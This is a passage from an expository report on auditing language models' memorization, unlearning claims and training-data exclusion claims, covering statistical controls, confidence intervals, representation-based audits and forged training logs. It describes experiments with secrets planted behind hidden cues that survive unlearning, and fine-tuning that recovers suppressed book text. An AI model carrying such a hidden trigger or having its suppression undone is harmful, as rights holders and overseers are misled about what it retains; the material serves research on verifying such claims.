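Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, came closer by using two snapshots of one model, OLMo 3 32B, taken before and after a middle stage of training. They took 5,000 Python functions from the data for that stage, gave each snapshot the first line of each function and some of the code before it, and had the snapshot write the rest of the function. They counted a completion as near-verbatim if its BLEU score was at least 0.75.

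The later snapshot gave near-verbatim completions for 1.6% of the functions, and the earlier one did so for 1.2%. For 0.5% of the functions, only the later snapshot did. The difference between the two rates is slightly smaller than 0.5 points because, for a few functions, only the earlier snapshot gave a near-verbatim completion. An auditor who tested only the later snapshot would have overstated the effect of this training stage about threefold.

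The 1.2% may reflect memorization rather than guesswork, because the functions were rewritten from public code and the earlier snapshot may have memorized something close to the originals. The comparison therefore measures how much memorization the middle stage added, which can be much less than the model's total.

Part of the 0.5% may also have a cause other than memorization. The middle stage included a lot of other material, which may have made the model better at programming. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference.

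They also looked for functions that the model had rewritten but still did the same thing. An AI coding agent wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version, and compared the results. They counted the versions as equivalent if at least 80% of the results agreed. Between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions, depending on the programming language and source, were equivalent only in the later snapshot and differed too much in wording for BLEU to catch.

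A control matters even more with such a loose measure because programmers often solve the same problem in equivalent ways. For C functions, the earlier snapshot generated an equivalent version 6.3% of the time.

### Canaries that are easy to guess

Auditors can also plant test items, called *canaries*, in the training data and then check whether the model reproduces them. A canary works only if a model trained without it would be very unlikely to produce it.

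Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, measured how often guessing alone succeeds. They had a language model write canaries to follow ordinary openings, then tried to guess the canaries using a model that had not trained on them. They divided the canaries by how predictable the continuation of each opening was, with the dividing line at a probability of about 1 in 550 for the most likely continuation.

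Guessing reproduced 32.1% of the easily predicted canaries and none of the hard-to-predict ones. An auditor who planted the easy kind could have recovered about a third of them from a model that had memorized nothing. With only 39 hard canaries, the true success rate of guessing them could be as high as 7.4% at the 95% confidence level.

A random nine-digit number avoids the problem, because a blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. But random numbers may be easier or harder to memorize than ordinary prose, so their recovery rate shouldn't be used to estimate the rate for novels or news articles.

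### Intervals for rare copies

Even if every match is a real copy, a rate estimated from a small count is uncertain. OpenAI reported 24 matches with news articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Another sample of 20 million, drawn in the same way, would probably contain a somewhat different number.

The Poisson distribution describes this variation when events are rare and independent. If samples of this size contained 15.4 matches on average, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or more, and if they averaged 35.7, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or fewer. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 15 to 36 matches, or 0.00008% to 0.00018% of conversations.

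The matches may not be independent. If one user asks for the same article three times, the log may contain three copies with one cause. Suppose the 24 matches came from eight users with three each. The interval for eight users is about 3.5 to 15.8, or 10 to 47 matches at three per user. The auditor should report how many users and articles the matches came from.

A count of zero also has an interval. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a copy, the chance of no copies in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

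$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This value is the upper limit on the rate at the 95% confidence level.

These intervals account only for sampling error. If a search finds 60% of known copies and returns 24 matches, the estimate is about 40 actual copies, with an interval of roughly 26 to 60. Missing records are harder to correct for. If the conversations that The New York Times accuses OpenAI of deleting contained copies more often than the surviving ones, the whole interval would be too low, and a larger sample from the surviving logs wouldn't fix it.

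### Why 68,000 outputs are not 68,000 trials

In another test, OpenAI's expert found no copies in more than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly selected articles. Dividing 3 by 68,000 gives an upper limit on the copying rate of 0.0044%, or about one copy in 23,000 outputs. But this assumes that the outputs are independent, and there were about 96 for each article. If the model has not memorized an article, all 96 outputs will lack copies for the same reason.

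Suppose the model has memorized one article in 1,000 and reproduces it every time someone asks. The true copying rate for such prompts is then 0.1%, so the expert would expect 68 copies in 68,000 independent trials. But a random selection of 710 articles has a 49% chance of including none of the memorized ones. All 68,000 outputs would then contain no copies, even though the true rate is about 23 times the supposed upper limit.

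Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*. If each article has *b* outputs and the correlation between outputs about the same article is ρ, the equivalent number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

For 68,000 outputs about 710 articles, the approximate limits are:

| Correlation within an article | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the copying rate |
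|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 6,500 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 710 | 0.4% |

When no output contains a copy, the correlation can't be estimated from the data. It is safest to assume it is 1 and use the number of articles as the sample size, which gives an upper limit of 3/710, or 0.42%. If the 710 articles were representative of the Times's six million, the model could still readily reproduce up to about 25,000 of them.

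The repeated attempts still make it less likely that the expert missed an article the model reproduces only occasionally. For any one article, 96 independent failures put an upper limit of about 3% on the chance that a single attempt with those prompts produces a copy. More failed attempts would lower that limit, but only testing more articles would improve the estimate of how many the model has memorized.

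### What an audit report should state

A reader can check an audit's error rate if the report gives these figures:

- the number of items tested, how the auditor chose them, and the number of outputs for each
- the number of matches, as a share of outputs and as a share of distinct items
- the number of controls, how the auditor chose them, the number of outputs for each, and how many of them matched
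- the match threshold or false-discovery rate, set before the search, and the smallest p-value that the controls allow
- the share of known copies that the search finds, including altered ones
- a confidence interval, with the unit it treats as independent, such as an article, an image or a user
- the number of records that were missing or that the auditor excluded, with the reasons

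## Testing a claim that data has been unlearned

People sometimes ask a developer to delete their data after a model has trained on it. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals a right to have companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Lawyers still disagree about how far that right applies to trained models. A developer who responds by changing the model needs a way to show that the change worked.

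An auditor can try to extract the item before and after the claimed unlearning. How to interpret the result depends on what the person who requested it wanted.

### Deleting a record and erasing its content

Che and colleagues distinguish two requests to a developer. *Record deletion* means removing a training item's influence on the model, and *content erasure* means making the text unrecoverable, whichever training item it came from.

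Suppose a newspaper asks for the deletion of a column whose last paragraph is quoted on 300 other websites. The developer deletes the column and trains a new model from scratch on everything else. The column has no influence on the new model's parameters, but the model can still reproduce the last paragraph because it learned that text from the quotations.

The developer could instead keep the old model and add a filter that blocks the paragraph. If the filter works, users can no longer get the text. But the parameters are unchanged, so the column still influences what the model writes.

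*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls the two aims removal and suppression, and argues that neither can replace the other. One of its examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contains no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it contains people's own photographs of him, and the model can draw a recognizable Mickey. Although nothing was unlearned in this case, it suggests that a model could still draw a studio's character after a developer deleted the studio's pictures and retrained it.

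Deleting the newspaper's 300 quotations as well would help erase the content, but the developer would also have to decide whether to delete parodies, summaries and translations. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spider-Man. Deleting only the official pictures leaves pictures of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything related to comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for other purposes.

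### How developers change a model

Retraining from scratch without the data removes its influence, but often takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Developers can reduce the computation by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' outputs. To delete an item, they remove it from its part and retrain only that part's model. They have to set this up before training, so it can't help with existing models.

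Most methods for language models train the existing model a little further:

- *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes its tokens less probable.
- *Gradient difference* does the same while continuing ordinary training on text the developer wants to keep.
- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer the model should avoid, and limits how hard the training pushes against it.

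Bogen and colleagues classify most such methods as suppression. They make the text less likely to appear but don't guarantee that the model resembles one that never saw it.

### Running the test

A retrieval audit of an unlearning claim needs five steps.

1. Extract the item from the original model. Record which prompts worked and how often.
2. Try to extract it from the changed model. Use the successful prompts again, then add openings of other lengths, openings from other documents that quote the item, and direct requests. Draw many samples from each prompt and count near-exact copies too. Keep some prompts secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to fail on them.
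3. Test similar items that the developer meant to keep. A model that has become too damaged to recite anything would also pass the second step.
4. Search the retained data for exact copies and near-duplicates of the item.
5. Run the same prompts on a counterfactual model, one trained without the item.

Suppose the original model produced the newspaper's paragraph in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and the changed model produced it in none of 1,000. If the attempts are independent, the rate has fallen from about 20% to below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But if the rate were 0.3%, someone who made another 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of getting the paragraph at least once. If the auditor can see the model's token probabilities, calculating the paragraph's probability directly is better than sampling.

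The fourth step can explain why a model still recites a passage after unlearning. As an earlier section described, a model retrained without any exact copy of its test passages can still complete many of them. If the retained data contains the passage 300 times, the auditor should expect the model to recite it even after the record is perfectly deleted.

The counterfactual model, which is trained without the item, is the hardest part to obtain. Bogen and colleagues warn that developers can rarely be sure they have excluded every copy and derivative of a work. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same prompt. Ideally, the auditor would therefore compare several counterfactual models. This is practical if the item was used only in a short final stage of training, because the developer can repeat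 that stage without the item, starting from a snapshot saved before it.

The combinations of results support different conclusions:

| Original model | Changed model | Counterfactual model | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No copies | No copies | The tested prompts no longer recover the content. The record's influence may be gone, but suppression would give the same result. |
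| Copies | Copies | No copies | The unlearning failed. The content is recoverable and the record still influences the model. |
| Copies | Copies | Copies | The content is recoverable, probably from retained data or by guessing. The test can't show whether the record's influence remains. |
| Copies | No copies | Copies | The developer suppressed the content. A model that had only lost the record would still produce it. |
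| No copies | No copies | Either | The test is uninformative, because it would have given the same result if the developer had done nothing. |

Without a counterfactual model, the auditor can still tell whether the tested prompts recover the content, but has much less evidence about the record.

For many deletion requests, a failed extraction would not show that the data was unlearned, because models can reproduce only a small share of their training data, and an item can influence a model without being extractable. Che and colleagues trained Pythia-410m so that it learned each secret as one of 256 almost equally likely continuations. A test based on the model's probabilities distinguished the secrets from unseen text perfectly. But with 16 guesses per secret, the researchers recovered only one secret in 16, the same rate as random guessing among the 256. If a developer claimed to have deleted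 one of these secrets, a failed extraction would be no evidence for the claim, since extraction usually failed before the deletion too.

### A secret that survived deletion

Che and colleagues also tested what happens when a verifier checks only one way of eliciting a secret. They fine-tuned two language models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data containing two kinds of planted secret. The models could produce an ordinary secret when given the opening of the document that contained it, but they produced the other kind only after a different cue planted elsewhere in the data.

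The researchers then ran gradient difference or NPO until a verifier that checked for word-for-word memorization classified both kinds of secret as forgotten. Before unlearning, Pythia produced the ordinary secrets 92% of the time and Qwen did so 83% of the time. The table shows the extraction rates after unlearning and each model's perplexity on retained text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting text.

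| Model | Method | Ordinary secret | Secret behind the other cue | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | NPO | 0.02 | 0.81 | 22.5 → 28.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gradient difference | 0.04 | 1.00 | 22.5 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | NPO | 0.12 | 1.00 | 21.3 → 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gradient difference | 0.08 | 1.00 | 21.3 → 60.2 |

Both unlearning methods worked on the ordinary secrets, so they weren't simply broken. The other secrets remained because the documents containing the planted cue were still in the retained data. Both methods also train on that data to preserve the model's abilities, and this preserved the link between the cue and the secret, which the verifier never tested.

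An auditor with an index of the retained data could have found the planted documents by searching for the secret, which they contained word for word. The auditor would not have needed to guess the cue.

The researchers planted this route deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such routes arise by accident. But a quotation could have a similar effect. If a blog introduces the newspaper's paragraph with its own sentence, the model may learn to recite the paragraph after that sentence. A verifier who prompts the model only with the column's opening would miss this.

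Unlearning can make a model worse at predicting text, which raises its perplexity. Gradient difference nearly tripled Qwen's perplexity, while NPO barely changed it but left slightly more of the ordinary secrets extractable.

### Copies that are blocked but still in the model

The usual extraction test counts only exact copies of training text, so an output filter can make it useless. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a language model from ever outputting an exact copy, but the model still leaked slightly altered training text. Copilot did much the same despite its own filter.

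Filters also need something to compare the output with, so the developer may have to keep the text that someone wanted deleted. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, saw signs of this in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it would have reproduced. An auditor should count such replies separately, because they are closer to evidence of memorization than of unlearning.

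An image generator can also retain memorized pictures in its parameters after it stops reproducing them. This is presumably what happens when one of the fixes that Majhi and Bagchi tested on Stable Diffusion stops the copying.

Training a chatbot to refuse requests can also leave memorized text in place. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by measuring coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within matching runs of at least five words. The base model's coverage was as high as 92%, and one run was 2,680 words long. After Meta trained the model to follow instructions, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. The researchers then trained that model on novels by Haruki Murakami, and coverage of other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

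The longest matches are better evidence than coverage, because coverage also counts common phrases. Before further training, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words from any of 81 books. After further training, the longest run from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 exceeded 460 words, although the prompts contained no passages from the books.

Further training might have taught the models the text, so the researchers checked this with *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels restored about as much of the book as training on Murakami's did, while training on computer-generated stories restored very little. The most plausible explanation is that the models already contained the book and training on familiar literary text made it accessible again.

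Che and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models certified as unlearned again produced the supposedly removed text after light training on loosely related public data. An auditor with permission to train the model could test for this by giving the changed model and a counterfactual model, one trained without the item, the same further training on data that lacks the item. If only the changed model then reproduces the item, the developer suppressed it without removing it.

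### Audits that look inside the model

Another weakness of output tests is that the developer controls the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* how easily a dishonest developer could exploit this in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. To fake the deletion of a whole category, they changed only the model's final layer. To fake the deletion of individual pictures, they detected when the verifier submitted those pictures and returned answers typical of unseen ones. Three standard output tests accepted the fakes 97.0% of the time for categories and 97.7% for individual pictures.

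Their alternative compares the original and changed models' *representations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each picture. It measures four things:

- whether the same units respond most strongly
- how far the whole list has moved
- whether the picture still has the same nearest neighbours
- how well it still fits in with other pictures of its kind

The audit makes the same measurements on retained pictures and shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" to find out how large a difference chance would produce. The combined result must depend on at least two of the four measures.

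This audit accepted genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time when a category was unlearned and 94.9% of the time when individual pictures were, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. On a small classifier, it took 4.37 seconds and used 1.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 91.2 seconds and 2.5 gigabytes for an older internal audit.

However, the audit often accepted incomplete work. When the researchers left out only 75% of the requested pictures during retraining, it accepted the result 84% of the time for categories and 65% of the time for individual pictures. A pass is therefore good evidence that the developer removed much of the requested data, but weak evidence that all of it is gone. Zhou and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on generative models.

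For language models, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure how much information about the deleted data remains in the representations. They used two benchmarks, one of which, TOFU, consists of facts about 200 invented authors. Their method works like this:

1. Run deleted and other items through the original and the changed model, and save each model's final internal representation.
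2. Train a simple classifier on each model's representations to tell the deleted items from the others.
3. Require the two classifiers to make nearly the same predictions, so that they can use only information present in both models.
4. Calculate how much these predictions reduce uncertainty about which items were deleted.

The result is measured in bits. If half the items are deleted ones, one bit means the classifiers can identify them perfectly, and zero means they do no better than guessing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, which alters the representations directly. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits.

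A standard score based on outputs rated RMU and a variant of NPO almost equally, at 0.72 and 0.73, although the variant left behind 0.14 bits of information, nearly twice as much as RMU. The number of bits also helped predict which models' deleted information could be recovered through further training. It correlated with the success of such attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a strong membership inference test.

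These bits measure whether someone can tell that an item was in the deleted set. They don't show that anyone could recover its text. A low number is weaker evidence than a high one, because a more powerful classifier might find information that a simple one misses.

The estimates also look rough. Goel and colleagues report how much information each method removed and how much it left. The two should add up to the amount in the original model, which is the same for every method. But for Llama the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

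### Building in an audit signal

A developer can also train a model so that its deleted items are easy to identify in an audit. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, score each text by how much less probable it has become. For a text of *n* tokens, the score is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{changed}}(y_t)\right]$$

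where each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If unlearning changed only the deleted texts, they would have high scores and the retained texts would have scores near zero. For methods that don't produce this difference, the researchers add a round of training that pushes the scores of deleted texts towards at least 6 and holds the others near zero. A score of 6 means that the tokens have become about 400 times less probable on average.

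The researchers measured the signal by how often a randomly chosen deleted text scored higher than a randomly chosen retained one. In one test on TOFU, the average over eleven unlearning methods rose from 94.4% to 99.7%, and the weakest method rose from 62.3% to 100%. On a collection of news articles, the average rose from 84.6% to 99.3%, but the models' performance on retained articles fell from 0.569 to 0.380. They suggest that the deleted and retained articles had too much in common.

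Such a large drop in probability could reveal to outsiders which texts someone had asked to delete. To hide the drop, the system drafts each reply with the original model and discards the draft if its score is too high. The signal is therefore poor proof that the data was removed. It shows that the developer processed the deletion request, but a model trained on the data still writes the replies.

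### Testing the unlearning method instead of the model

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests an unlearning method by running it many times. In each run, the auditor adds a random half of a set of candidate items to the training data, trains a model, unlearns those items and tries to guess from the final model which items were included. If unlearning works, the guesses should be no better than chance.

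Auditors try to tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the items, then convert their success into a minimum value for ε, which measures how different the two models are. In the simplest version of the guarantee, no outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one model as with the other. An ε of 0 means that nobody could tell them apart, while an ε of 16 allows a ratio of almost nine million.

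On a collection of small photographs, ε was at least 79.5 for a method based on gradient ascent, and at least 81.5 for training further on the retained pictures. Ordinary accuracy would have been little warning. After the further training, the model classified 59% of the deleted pictures correctly, compared with 53% of unseen ones. A third method had a mathematical guarantee, but the proof assumed a simpler kind of training problem, and the method's ε was at least 142.5.

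Methods whose guarantees did apply gave much lower values. The minimum for one was about zero, even with settings that allowed an ε of 100,000. That method may work far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit may have been unable to detect its failures. Results also depend on the data, since gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare. A high value can therefore refute a claim of unlearning, but the audit can't confirm one.

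The methods without valid guarantees took 50 training runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 more to test them. That is practical for small models, but very few developers could afford to train a leading language model 60 times.

### What the developer has to provide

These four audits need much more cooperation than an extraction test:

| Audit | Access it needs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Both models, running where the verifier can read their representations | Image classifiers |
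| Goel and colleagues | The internals of both models, and examples of deleted and retained data | Language models, mainly of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Token probabilities from both models, with the developer calculating the score | Language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | The ability to rerun training and unlearning, with the starting parameters and the order of the data | A small image classifier and a small text model |

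The first three require the developer to keep the original model at least until the audit is over, and someone who wants their data deleted may reasonably object to that.

An auditor also has to confirm that the model and surrounding software being tested are the ones customers use. Che and colleagues showed why by storing a secret in the software that served an unmodified language model's replies. Standard membership inference tests did about as well as chance, but the service returned the secret every time it received the right cue. Inspecting the model's representations wouldn't have helped, because the model had never contained the secret.

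### When the only concern is what users can obtain

Testing the outputs may be enough for a novelist who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing her book, whatever the model's internal representations still contain. If nobody can extract the text, she loses no sales to the chatbot, and a few tenths of a bit of leftover information about which items were deleted does her no obvious harm.

European law has accepted a similar argument about search engines. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links when people in member states searched for a person's name. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information, but it had to prevent people from finding the links through such searches, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Bogen and colleagues expect that courts would judge suppression in AI models by a similar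 standard of reasonable effort, and would want to know how hard the text is to extract.

The argument is sound for a chatbot that customers can only send prompts to, as long as the auditor tests the whole service with prompts the developer hasn't seen. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or its filters, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

If users can train a model further, a test of what they can obtain from it has to include further training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used the companies' own fine-tuning services to make GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduce suppressed text from books, so users could obtain that text too. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it further, and can run it without the developer's filters.

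Output tests also can't settle a complaint about consent. A patient may object to a company using her medical records at all, even if the model never repeats any of them. To answer her, the company would need to show which data it used to train the replacement model.

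## Testing a claim that data was never used

A company that tells a patient it never trained on her medical records is making a data-exclusion claim. An auditor can test the claim by searching the training data the company hands over, or by prompting the model and inferring from its outputs what it was trained on. Either method can disprove the claim, but proving it is much harder, because the company may hand over the wrong data and a model can be trained on a record without ever repeating it.

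According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI said in an October 2026 court brief that it had used a blocklist to filter out the domains of the news publishers suing it and had not fine-tuned GPT-3 on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a published collection of the paper's articles.

Outsiders can't check the blocklist by prompting ChatGPT. If the model reproduces an article, the text may have come from a copy on another website, which a filter on the publishers' own domains would have missed. Failure to reproduce an article is only weak evidence that OpenAI excluded it. An auditor would need to see the blocklist, find out when OpenAI applied it and to which models' data, and search the data that remained.

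### Proving which data produced a model

If an auditor searches a training set supplied by the developer and finds no trace of a patient's records, the result proves little without evidence that the model was trained on that exact set. The developer may have supplied an earlier version of the data, left out a small collection used late in training, or deleted the records shortly before handing over the data.

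The verifier could train a new model on the declared data and compare it with the developer's model. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Small numerical differences between computers also mean that retraining produces slightly different parameters even when the developer has declared the data honestly.

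Choi and colleagues propose a cheaper procedure, called *proof of training data*. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The procedure works like this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every training item, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the item changes. Hashing all these codes together with a random number gives a single number, the seed.
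2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the items.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The data between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed from the declared data and confirms that it gives the declared starting parameters and order.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has freshly memorized the segment just before it.
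6. The verifier looks for unusually large changes between neighbouring checkpoints, retrains the suspicious segments, and compares the results with the declared checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to alter the declared data after training. If a developer trains on the patient's records and later deletes them from the declared set, the seed changes, and so does the order of all the other items. The real checkpoints won't match the new order.

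The fifth step uses the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts an item. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss of }W\text{ on held-out items}-\text{loss of }W\text{ on }d$$

In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average memorization score for a segment peaked at the checkpoint right after it and then gradually declined. A developer who invents checkpoints without training on the declared data won't produce this pattern. A developer who joins the start of a declared training run to the end of a secret one won't either, because memorization of the earlier segments stops abruptly at the join. Checking 1% of the items adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining.

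The procedure has a serious weakness for testing exclusion claims, because a developer can compute the seed from the declared data and then mix in secret items during training. The memorization test can't detect these items because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with 18 training segments. They increased the data in one segment by 50% with similar web text, or by 5% with computer code. Both additions caused a visible jump between checkpoints, and retraining the segment exposed them.

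A single book is far smaller than the 5% addition. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million tokens, as much as 190 novels of 130,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions and "thus cannot yet detect copyright violations". Retraining segments at random wouldn't help much either. If the secret data is in one of 18 segments and the verifier retrains three, the chance of picking the right one is one in six, and even then a single novel might change the result too little to notice.

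The procedure also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and parameters, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, because those attempts don't exist before training begins.

### Forging the training record

A simpler log, without an order fixed in advance, can be forged. At each training step, a program calculates how each item in a small batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change. If one item in a batch of two would raise a parameter by 3 and the other by 1, the parameter rises by 2. Two different items that would each raise it by 2 have the same effect, so the log could list either pair.

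Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned this into a way of removing an item from the record:

1. Find every step whose batch contained the item.
2. For each of these steps, draw many alternative batches from the rest of the data.
3. Calculate the change that each alternative would have made to the model.
4. Replace the original batch in the log with the closest alternative.

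Forging the log removes the item from it but leaves the checkpoints and the final model unchanged. A verifier who repeats a forged step gets almost the declared result.

Large batches make forgery easier, because averages over many items vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the changes that single items would cause, the change from a random batch of *b* items differs from the overall average by ε or more with probability at most

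$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the batch size halves this limit, so two large random batches are likely to be close to the overall average and therefore to each other. Thudi and colleagues tested their method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended about 0.000001 away from the declared parameters. Even when they drew the substitutes from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the collection, the error stayed below 0.0001.

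Thudi and colleagues, writing about unlearning, concluded that a developer could claim to have removed an item without changing the model. A forged log could likewise support a claim that an item was never used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) considers a model owner who produces such a log to rebut a membership inference result.

The forgeries may be easier to detect than these experiments suggest. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repeats of a training step differ because of hardware and software. They tested several kinds of network on tables, images and text. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so a verifier who accepts only errors as small as those between honest repeats would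 catch them.

Better forgeries might still be possible. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may produce exactly the same change in a simple network. But most of these batches contain impossible items, such as images with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a valid batch would take too much computation.

Choi and colleagues' seed is another defence, since a developer who has to follow a fixed order can't choose which items go into which batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It also protects against two known methods of forgery.

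Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's parameters nor a log of its training can prove that an item was absent from the training data. The proof has to come from a training procedure that outsiders can check, so developers have to prepare for the audit before training starts.

Even a perfect record of training doesn't show how the developer assembled the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a developer who knows the audit data in advance, builds a training set designed to pass, and then trains on it honestly. A proof of training can't detect this because every training step took place as declared.

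### Deleting a text without deleting what it taught

Once the auditor has the right training set, they need a rule for deciding whether a text is in it. Most rules are based on shared runs of characters or tokens. OpenAI checked whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data by looking for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta did the same for Llama 3 with runs of eight tokens.

In the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested what such rules miss. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, completed 151,598 passages from them. For each of several values of *n*, the researchers deleted every stretch of 50 tokens that shared a run of *n* tokens with any of these passages, then trained a new model. When *n* is 50, this deletes only exact copies.

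| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training data kept | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

After the exact deletion, models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters also completed about 40% of their passages, and one with 304 million completed 48%.

Examples of the surviving passages show how near-duplicates and patterns get past the deletion:

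- Many web pages quote the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, but with small differences in spelling or punctuation.
- A genealogy website uses the same sentences for every surname, so the model could complete a deleted page from the pages about other families.
- Pages from a slide-sharing site print each presentation's title twice, so the model only had to copy the title it had just been given.

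When deletion was stricter, fewer famous quotations survived, but more patterns did, such as the ten times table. The team found no passage that the model seemed to have composed without such clues.

Given these results, the fact that a model can recite a newspaper's paragraph doesn't prove that the developer kept the newspaper's own pages in the training data. But if a search of that data finds no exact copies, the newspaper would have good reason to reject this as proof that its text wasn't used, because the model could have learned the same words from slightly different copies.

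An auditor who used a stricter rule, flagging any text that shares a five-token run with the listed passages, would flag a great deal of unrelated text. Five-token runs are often common phrases, and deleting everything that shared one with those passages removed 31% of the training data.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the rule. Liu and colleagues showed that someone can arrange training data so that it shares no long run with a chosen text, yet a model trained on it still learns to reproduce that text. They did this with recent texts, including part of a New York Times article, and models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Some models needed only a few training steps, and larger ones generally did better. A search for overlapping runs would have found nothing in that data, so they recommend that developers report other measures of similarity too.

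### Why membership inference can't prove use

If the developer won't share its training data, outsiders can examine only the model's outputs. Most training items never appear there as copies, so researchers have tried to detect them through membership inference, which relies on weaker evidence than a copy. Many of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often hide.

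Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, tested whether documents were in a model's training data using only the text it generates. They gave the model the opening of a document, sampled many continuations, and measured how much of the real ending appeared in them. The more that appeared, the more likely the document was to have been in the training data. The method often matched or beat tests that use token probabilities. It worked less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models, so a low score on a newer model is weak evidence that its developer excluded a document.

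A high score isn't proof of use either, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A judge would need to know the test's *false-positive rate*, which is

$$\Pr(\text{the test indicates use}\mid\text{the model trained without the text})$$

Measuring this directly would require many counterfactual models. Researchers can train small ones in a laboratory, but for a model like ChatGPT, outsiders don't even know the rest of the training data or exactly how it was trained.

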